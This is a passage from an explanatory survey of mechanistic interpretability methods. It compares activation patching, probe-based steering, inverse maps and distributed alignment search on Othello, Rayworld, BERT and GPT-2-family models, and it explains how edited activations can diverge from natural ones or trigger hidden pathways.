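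In ordinary Othello, pseudoinverse injection and the inverse map worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards. A separate test, without board edits, helps explain why. When the researchers stopped the last two layers from reading earlier moves, the network's predictions barely got worse, but blocking layer 5 and every later layer made them clearly worse. The network therefore seems to have built its representation of the board by about layer 5 and to work out the legal moves from there. This fits the failure of Hazineh and colleagues' late edits.

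Unreachable boards might seem to explain the failures. When discs never flip, the number of moves fixes how many discs each colour has, so no game can reach a board with one colour changed. To check, the researchers searched exhaustively for games leading to each edited board, and also tried flipping two discs of opposite colours, which keeps the counts right. These are the results for the inverse map:

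| Rules and edit | Reachable boards | Unreachable boards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello, one disc | +0.83 | +0.79 |
| Adjacent placement with flips, one disc | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| Adjacent placement without flips, two discs | +0.88 | +0.65 |

In ordinary Othello, all three methods did about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, which agrees with Li and colleagues. In the last row, fidelity was 0.78 on reachable boards and 0.08 on unreachable ones, where the edit spoiled much of the remaining output.

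This failure came from the inverse map, not from an inability of the network to handle unreachable boards. The researchers had fitted the map to positions from every stage of the game. When they fitted it only to positions 20 moves into the game, where they made the edits, its score for flipping one disc rose from −0.03 to +0.86, although the boards were still unreachable and the network was unchanged. The new map also worked after 18 or 22 moves, but it failed after 19 or 21, when it is the other player's turn.

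### When a square fixes its disc's colour

The version with ordinary placement and no flips has a different problem, because its training games don't determine what the edit should do. Every game fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a white disc on d3, for example, never occurs. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard. Colours alternate along every row and column, so a player can enclose only one disc at a time, and the new disc continues the pattern by landing two squares from another of the same colour. Each diagonal has only one colour, so nobody can enclose anything diagonally.

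Two rules therefore fit all the training games equally well:

- **Colour rule:** White may play where the new disc encloses black discs.
- **Occupancy rule:** White may play on an empty white square of the checkerboard if the next two squares in some direction along the row or column are occupied.

Suppose Black opens with d3 and a researcher then changes that disc to white. The rules now give different answers:

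| Rule | White's moves before the edit | White's moves after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 | c5, d6, e3, f4, f5 |
| Occupancy | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 |

The simulator applies the colour rule, so it counts the unchanged moves as an error. But a network that learned the occupancy rule would predict every training game perfectly and have no separate representation of colour to edit. A disc's colour adds nothing to the causal state (the least information needed for the best possible predictions) once its square is known. The scores near −1 fit this explanation but don't prove that the network uses the occupancy rule, because an ineffective edit would give the same result.

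This problem is different from reachability. In ordinary Othello, the training games show how discs of either colour behave on almost every square, so even an unreachable board has a well-supported answer.

### Moving discs: steering fails where overwriting works

The second environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines across a flat area, and the network receives only a one-dimensional picture of them. The picture is made by casting rays from a single point and recording which disc each ray hits. Each edit moves one disc to another place and, unlike the Othello edits, always gives a valid state.

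Probes could read the discs' positions and velocities well. In the standard version with 128 rays, the linear probe scored 0.872 and the nonlinear one 0.973. But steering with the probes failed. Even when the linear probe read the new position exactly, the disc stayed where it was in the predicted picture. Steering with the inverse map, given the same positions, succeeded.

| Rays | How the target describes the discs | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
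|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Exact position | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| 5 | Exact position | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| 5 | Appearance, in 14 categories | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

In the last row, the target describes how wide each disc looks and how far across the picture it is. Steering worked best with this description, which suggests that the network's variables are closer to features of the picture than to positions on a map. The linear probe's score was again a poor guide to how well steering would work. In a version with eight rays, replacing exact positions with a plain grid of 30 cells roughly halved the probe's score, from 0.886 to 0.466, but raised the index for gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.35.

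When Brodjian and colleagues fed intermediate activations straight into the output layer, a rough version of the next picture appeared by layer 3 and most of it by layer 5. The inverse map began to work well at about the same depth. They conclude that the map produces an approximation of this half-finished picture. The researcher therefore controls the disc's position by changing a representation of the picture, so the map's success doesn't mean that the network stores positions.

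They then tested whether different training would lead the network to keep a more map-like state. In a new version with eight rays, the viewpoint changed at every step, and the network had to form its internal state before receiving the next viewpoint. That state therefore had to contain enough information to draw the scene from any viewpoint. The index for exact positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. When the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the improvement disappeared, as the idea of the causal state predicts.

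All these scores are for a single prediction. A change to a simulator's state carries forward by itself, but a transformer rereads the original history at every step. In 32 Rayworld cases, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the first picture and −0.63 one step later. To make the change last, the researchers had to rewrite the earlier pictures as well. So an internal edit is poorly suited to questions about what would happen several steps later, unless the researcher also edits the history.

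### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In grammar, an internal edit can change how a model represents a sentence's structure while leaving the words the same. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If the model treated the verb as part of the clause, it should make the verb agree with "officers" instead. Editing the input can't test this in isolation, because the words determine where the clause ends.

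Their method, AlterRep, first finds eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then splits the activation h at the missing word into the part h<sub>N</sub> that is perpendicular to all eight directions and a component along each direction w. In a notation equivalent to theirs, with each w of length 1, the two edited activations are

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w$$

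All components of h<sup>+</sup> point towards "inside the clause", and all those of h<sup>−</sup> point towards "outside". The researchers set α to 4, so a component of −0.5 becomes +2 in h<sup>+</sup>. This makes the edit stronger than a reflection and could push the activation beyond its usual range, although other values of α gave similar trends.

The researchers used only past-tense verbs in the sentences for finding the directions. Forms such as "liked" are the same for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to carry information about number. They also used the same words inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

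Probes could detect in every layer whether a word was inside a relative clause, but only edits to the middle layers changed agreement as grammar predicts. This resembles the Othello results, where probes could still read the board in layers where edits no longer had an effect. In the 12-layer version of BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents relative clauses as a general category.

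### What failed and successful edits can show

A failed edit may reflect a poor method instead of a fact about the network. On the same chess network, Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, with only a few active at once. These edits barely improved on the 41% that the network scored with no edit, while edits based on plain linear probes raised the score to 88.8%. Without the linear probe result, the researchers might have concluded that the network's representation of the board couldn't be edited.

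When an edit to the internal representation fails, one way to look for the cause is to make the same change through the input, if the rules allow it. In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues ran the simulator backwards from the edited state to get a full history, gave that history to the network, and patched the resulting activation into the original run. From the middle layers onwards, the index was about +0.9. The network could therefore respond to the change, and the failure came from the steering methods or the description of the disc's position. If such a patch also fails, the activation at that point probably doesn't control the output. This check can't be used for unreachable boards, which are often the reason for using a latent intervention.

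A successful edit shows that changing the activation can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on the same representation without the edit. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board did, which suggests a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Edits to the board representation still worked in this part of the game, reducing the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. The network may use both routes, or the edit may override the one it normally follows. An edit can also produce the predicted output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate, and its success rate alone can't show whether this happened.

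## Whether an internal edit works through the network's normal mechanism

Activation patching can also work through pathways that ordinary inputs never activate, even when both inputs follow the rules. A patched run combines activations from two inputs, and the combination may be one that no single input produces. Grant and colleagues studied how often this divergence from natural states occurs and when it undermines conclusions about the network.

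### Two natural states can combine into an unnatural one

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One input gives the state c + (r, 0), at the right-hand edge, and another gives c + (0, r), at the top. A researcher takes the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second. The new state is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

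$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41r$$

This is outside the disc, so no input in the class produces it.

The proof shows that some swaps must land outside the disc, but it doesn't show how many. If the states are spread evenly over the disc and the researcher picks pairs at random, about 9% of swaps land outside. Rotating the axes first, as DAS does, wouldn't help, because a disc keeps the same shape when rotated.

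Grant and colleagues also prove, more generally, that swaps are certain to stay among the natural states only if every combination of the neurons' natural values is natural. Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Correlated neurons don't meet it. The problem resembles the chess position in which White has a dark-squared bishop on g5 and all eight pawns, two of them still on b2 and d2. Each piece is on a permitted square, but the combination can't arise.

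They then measured divergence for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is the version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap. They measured how far the altered activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two samples of natural activations. This shows that divergence is common, but not that the conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

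### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues define the set of such changes for a function ψ, which can be the whole remainder of the network, and a set of states X:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

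Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with three hidden units, whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each B state:

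| State | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First natural A state | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A state | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B state | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so through the third unit, which never fires on a natural state. The second produces the same hidden unit values as a natural A state, so the later layers behave normally. But its input to those units is unnatural, because part of the score comes from a feature that neither A state has. The second edit therefore doesn't undermine a claim about later layers, but it is misleading about which features normally make the network choose A.

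Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Either edit would support the claim that this direction can control the answer, without showing that the network normally uses it.

An edit that seems harmless on the test inputs may also have unwanted effects on other inputs. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, and receives an extra context value. After the first edit, the network chooses C once that value passes 0.75, whereas without the edit the threshold is 1.25. Tests with context values below 0.75 would miss this change.

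### Training edits to resemble natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS learns. Suppose an edit should produce a state in which one variable is 3 and another is 5. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs that have those values and averages them to get a target, h<sub>CL</sub>. The counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the edited activation ĥ and this target:

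$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert}$$

The first term measures how far apart the two activations are, and the second lowers the loss as their directions become more similar. The researchers add this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual DAS loss. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

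They also tested a modified loss on artificial data, applying it only to the dimensions that hold the causal variables. Replacing the usual DAS loss with this one reduced the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way also worked better on classes they had not seen. Across 30 training runs, those with more divergence tended to have lower accuracy on unseen classes. But the runs used different losses, so the correlation doesn't show that divergence caused the lower accuracy.

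The method needs natural inputs with the right combination of values. Few examples in the language-model experiment's original dataset qualified, so the researchers generated new ones. The method would have nothing to average for an Othello board that no game can reach. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

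*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a patch along a single direction can succeed for the wrong reason. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input, x. The three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit normally affects the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching along their combination uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second.

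Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should predict "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that carries the order of the two names, once in the hidden neurons of an MLP layer and once in the residual stream. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect. They removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in these dimensions and patched again. From the residual stream direction, they removed the part that can't be read by the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name.

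| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

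A reduction of 100% means the model prefers neither name, and more than 100% reverses the preference. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. The researchers found an even stronger misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the layer learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and checking any direction by other means.

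Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the correct direction can fail the same test. In the copying network, the third unit's direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part and patched again, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

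This counterexample depends on a choice of scale. Removing part of a direction shortens it, which weakens the patch. If the researcher restores the correct direction to length 1, the output is 5 and the direction passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network on either scale. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They defend it in GPT-2 by arguing that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

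Wu and colleagues also argue that changing only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and they point out that a patch could halve a preference that was tiny to begin with. But GPT-2's average preference in this task was large, with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that preference would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one MLP layer, even though it rarely changes the answer.

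Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. One such direction made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained this way may only insert the source's answer. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because its test sentences used new names and templates.

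These points reflect a disagreement about what counts as a mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP directions as real facts about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer could contain two opposing signals that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely to be common. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the rest of the activation must counteract the DAS direction, as in the CausalGym results, where one direction outscored the whole activation. Neither measurement shows whether the network uses the two opposing parts.

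### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, but a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any reversible map between activations and an algorithm's variables, they can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can itself compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the required output.

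They confirmed this on the task with Mary and John, where flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. Such models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. The maps also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the map required may still reveal something about what a model has learned.

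A high score is therefore informative only if the map is limited. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that limit, because a strict one may miss variables that the network uses. Restricting the map to rotations doesn't rule out misleading directions, since the ones Makelov and colleagues found were linear.

### Planting pathways to learn which successes are false

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits used the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

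Each added unit reads the input to an MLP layer a few layers after the edit and computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b), \qquad b = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{D}} u \cdot x' + \delta$$

where x is the layer's input, u is a chosen direction, 𝒟 is the set of test prompts and δ is a small margin. If the largest value of u · x on any prompt is 3 and the margin is 0.2, the unit stays at 0 on every prompt. If an edit pushes the value to 4, the unit outputs 0.8 and can influence the answer. The researchers planted 24 such units at a time, in one of four ways:

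- **Silent:** new units that write directly to the output.
- **Hijack:** units that drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** units that drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

They then ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including some without planted pathways. They counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer but the answer changed back when they switched the planted pathways off.

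### Distance from natural states is a poor warning

One precaution is to distrust edits that leave the activation far from any natural one. Liu and Chen measured the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural ones (local PCA). They scored each measure by how often it ranks an edit that succeeds through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than one that succeeds through the normal mechanism, where guessing would score 0.5.

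On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway. Edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the normal one. On the agreement task, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger edit. This difference partly reflects how strong they made the planted pathways, so a naturally occurring pathway might behave differently.

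Distance was better at identifying edits that relied on planted pathways when all interventions were included, whether or not they succeeded. It helped little or not at all among successful edits alone, which researchers usually base their claims on.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a more direct check. It isolates the unnatural part of an edited activation, adds that part to natural activations and tests whether the output changes. The check scored between 0.23 and 0.87 on edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, depending on the model, task and pathway.

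### Clamping later neurons to their usual range

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the edit:

1. Run the network on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the edited run.
2. Record the usual range of each MLP neuron in the later layers, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
3. Repeat the edited run, forcing each of these neurons to stay within its range.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

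The score, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\Pi})\big)}{\mathrm{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

where LD is the logit difference after the edit and LD<sub>Π</sub> is the same difference with the neurons clamped. If an edit gives a difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical difference on natural prompts is 3, the score is 1. The edit then owes as much to unusual activity as a typical natural decision has in total.

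This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model for silent, hijack and distributed pathways. The silent result is almost guaranteed, because the planted units' usual range is zero and clamping them to it switches them off. All three types push single neurons outside their usual range, which is what the test detects.

In-range pathways are the harder test. The last column below is for a variant that first moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted through similar natural activations. This variant can detect some unusual combinations.

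| Model | Task | Local-PCA distance | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Small | Agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
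| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps on the three larger models but still leaves Qwen2.5-7B at chance on gender. That result comes from only six of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen consider in-range pathways an open problem.

### DAS often learns to use the planted pathways

Because DAS trains on the model's output, it may end up using a hidden pathway if one is easier to use. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which these pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. The ranges cover the silent, hijack and distributed types.

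| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

A high DAS score on the gender task would therefore not have been evidence about the model's normal mechanism. In GPT-2, the natural signal for agreement is strong, and DAS mostly used it. DAS also relied less on in-range pathways, which accounted for 6% to 25% of its successes on gender.

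Training the directions on the unmodified model didn't fully solve the problem. After planting the pathways, Liu and Chen applied these directions at up to four times the normal strength, and 31% to 77% of the successes on the gender task depended mainly on silent, hijack or distributed pathways. So even an edit along a genuine direction can work through a hidden pathway if it is too strong.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. Without access to most of the genuine signal, it still changed 8% to 26% of answers on the gender task. Planted pathways were mainly responsible for 76% to 100% of these successes.

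On GPT-2, the researchers penalised unnatural activity in later layers during DAS training. For ordinary DAS on gender, this cut the share of successes that ran mainly through planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. For restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. The penalty can steer DAS towards the normal mechanism only if that mechanism is within the space DAS is allowed to search.

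### What happens in networks nobody has modified

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. They added the task with Mary and John for three of the four models.

For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model and task, and most averages were 0.0%. An edit's distance from natural activations also had little relation to its clamping score.

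Restricted DAS gave a similar result in the Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS changed 24% to 33% of answers when the researchers excluded only the direction of greatest variance and the ordinary DAS direction. None of these successes was suspect, and the total number of suspect successes stayed at zero out of 2,232. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

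Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of examples, and 49 of its 154 successes (32%) were suspect. When the researchers excluded the top four directions instead of one, 47 of 155 (30%) were suspect. On gender, the corresponding counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspect cases came from edits at the last token. At that position, full patches and mean-difference patches produced no suspect successes, and ordinary DAS produced two out of 808.

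Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no known answer to check them against. The neurons involved are active on ordinary prompts, but the edits drove them beyond their usual range. Clamping them may make later layers compensate, which would distort the score. The ranges come from a few sentence templates, so testing more varied text might show that some of this activity is normal.

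The low rates elsewhere are also limited evidence, because the test can miss wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80% to 94% of these successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when the neurons stayed in range. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another word. For the two largest models, it checked only every second MLP layer.

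These results don't settle the earlier dispute, because Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected patches to be more reliable. Their warning mainly concerned the hidden neurons of MLP layers, which Liu and Chen didn't edit in this check.

### Moving edited activations back towards natural ones

Another approach is to correct the activation after editing it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a language model's activations. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic examples, usually images. Liu and Chen describe the method as moving an edited activation back towards the kind the language model normally produces.

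Requiring an edited activation to be close to natural ones can remove obvious distortions, but it checks the activation only where the researcher edited it. Full patching already meets this requirement because it inserts an activation from a real input, but the rest of the run still comes from a different input. After an edit to Othello-GPT's internal board representation, for example, later layers can still read the original moves. Liu and Chen's results also show that an activation can be close to natural ones and still trigger a hidden pathway.

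Correction can also undo the intended change. If no legal game leads to the edited board, the nearest natural activation represents some other board.

Even a successful correction can be hard to interpret. In the small example with classes A and B, Grant and colleagues moved the edited states to the nearest point between the two natural A states, which is halfway between them. The network doesn't classify that point as A, and the score fell to zero. They concluded that divergence had caused the original effect. But a point between two natural states may not be natural itself, so the zero score doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant to class A.

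Some software instead flags suspicious edits without correcting them. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes such a check for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It flags patched activations that are far from natural ones, then labels them harmless if they have little effect and pernicious if they have a large one. Researchers also hope to see a large effect from a genuine edit, so the pernicious label is only a reason to investigate. The check would miss edits that reach a hidden pathway while staying close to natural activations.

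## What changes when only the counterfactual changes

Researchers can measure how much the choice of counterfactual input matters by repeating an experiment with a different counterfactual while keeping the network and task fixed. If the results differ by more than they do between runs with the same counterfactual, the change of counterfactual is probably responsible.

Many of these comparisons use the task with Mary and John, which is called indirect object identification (IOI). Here, GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task, meaning a set of components that together produce the behaviour. It has 26 attention heads, including these types:

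- Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads help to detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from "John".
- Name movers copy the remaining name to the output.
- Negative name movers favour the wrong name.
- Backup name movers are the backup heads for the name movers.

### Random noise or another name

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study is an early systematic comparison of two ways to alter a token in a prompt. The first adds Gaussian noise to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation between embeddings. The second replaces the token with a related one, so the altered prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

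On IOI, Zhang and Nanda altered only the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary". They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. These are the detections over 500 prompts when they measured the probability of the right name:

| Type of head | Replacement name | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
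| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The result in the last row depends on the choice of measure. After the replacement, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could hardly lower it further. Both methods found both negative name movers when the researchers used the logit difference instead.

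Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the network's normal operation. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacing "John" with "Mary" swapped the two names' roles but preserved this pattern, whereas noise split the attention between them, 26% and 21%. This split isn't clear evidence of disruption. If noise hides who is giving the apple, either name could be the answer, so a working network should favor neither.

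The other two results are more convincing. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. One duplicate-token head appeared to harm performance under noise, although earlier work had found that it helps. Its usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared. To separate missing information from disruption, a researcher could replace the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Carol", which also removes the repetition but keeps the sentence natural.

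Noise and token replacement also gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing the subject with a related one. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate how localised a computation is. They recommend replacement whenever a suitable token exists.

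### Different name swaps change different variables

Natural replacements can also give different results because they change different facts about the sentence. The table shows five ways to alter the names in the example.

| Names in the prompt | Repeated name | Where it first appears | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | John | Second | Mary |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | First | John |
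| John and Mary … John | John | First | Mary |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Bob | Second | Alice |
| Alice and Bob … John | None | – | Alice or Bob |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | – | Alice or Bob |

Changing the final name in the prompt to "Mary" changes both which name is repeated and where that name first appears. If patching a head between the two prompts changes the answer, the head could carry either piece of information.

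Reversing the first two names changes the position of the repeated name but not the name itself. If the S-inhibition heads pass on the position, patching them from "John and Mary … John" into the original should make the model answer "John", even though the right answer to both prompts is "Mary". If they pass on the name, the patch should have no effect. A researcher who used only pairs with different right answers would miss this test.

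Zhang and Nanda found that their results depended heavily on which names they changed. They missed most of the name movers when they changed only the final name, but found all three with almost every method they tried when they replaced only the first two names. They suggest that the first change traces the right name or its position, while the second shows where the model processes the names themselves. However, replacing only the first two names also removes the repetition. Renaming consistently, as in "Alice and Bob … Bob", would change the names and keep the repetition.

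### Why distant pairs make patching harder to interpret

Even with one pair of prompts, noising and denoising can rank the same heads differently. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Let Y(r, m) be the output measure when the network runs on input r but one component takes its value from input m. With x as the clean input and x′ as the corrupted one, the interaction is

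$$\mathrm{INT} = \underbrace{\big[Y(x,x) - Y(x,x')\big]}_{\text{noising}} - \underbrace{\big[Y(x',x) - Y(x',x')\big]}_{\text{denoising}}$$

Suppose the output is the component's value multiplied by a value from the rest of the network, and both are 2 on the clean input. If both are 0 on the corrupted input, noising gives an effect of 4 and denoising gives 0, so the interaction is 4. If both are 1 instead, the effects are 2 and 1, and the interaction is 1. Halving the difference between the clean and corrupted values cuts the interaction to a quarter.

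In general, the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's activation moves between the two inputs, how far the activations that bypass it move, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. If the later layers respond linearly, there is no interaction, however far the activations move.

In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. For IOI it was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names within the prompt and 0.509 when they used three new names. The network, task and components were the same in both IOI experiments, so the change in counterfactual accounts for the drop. With three new names, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

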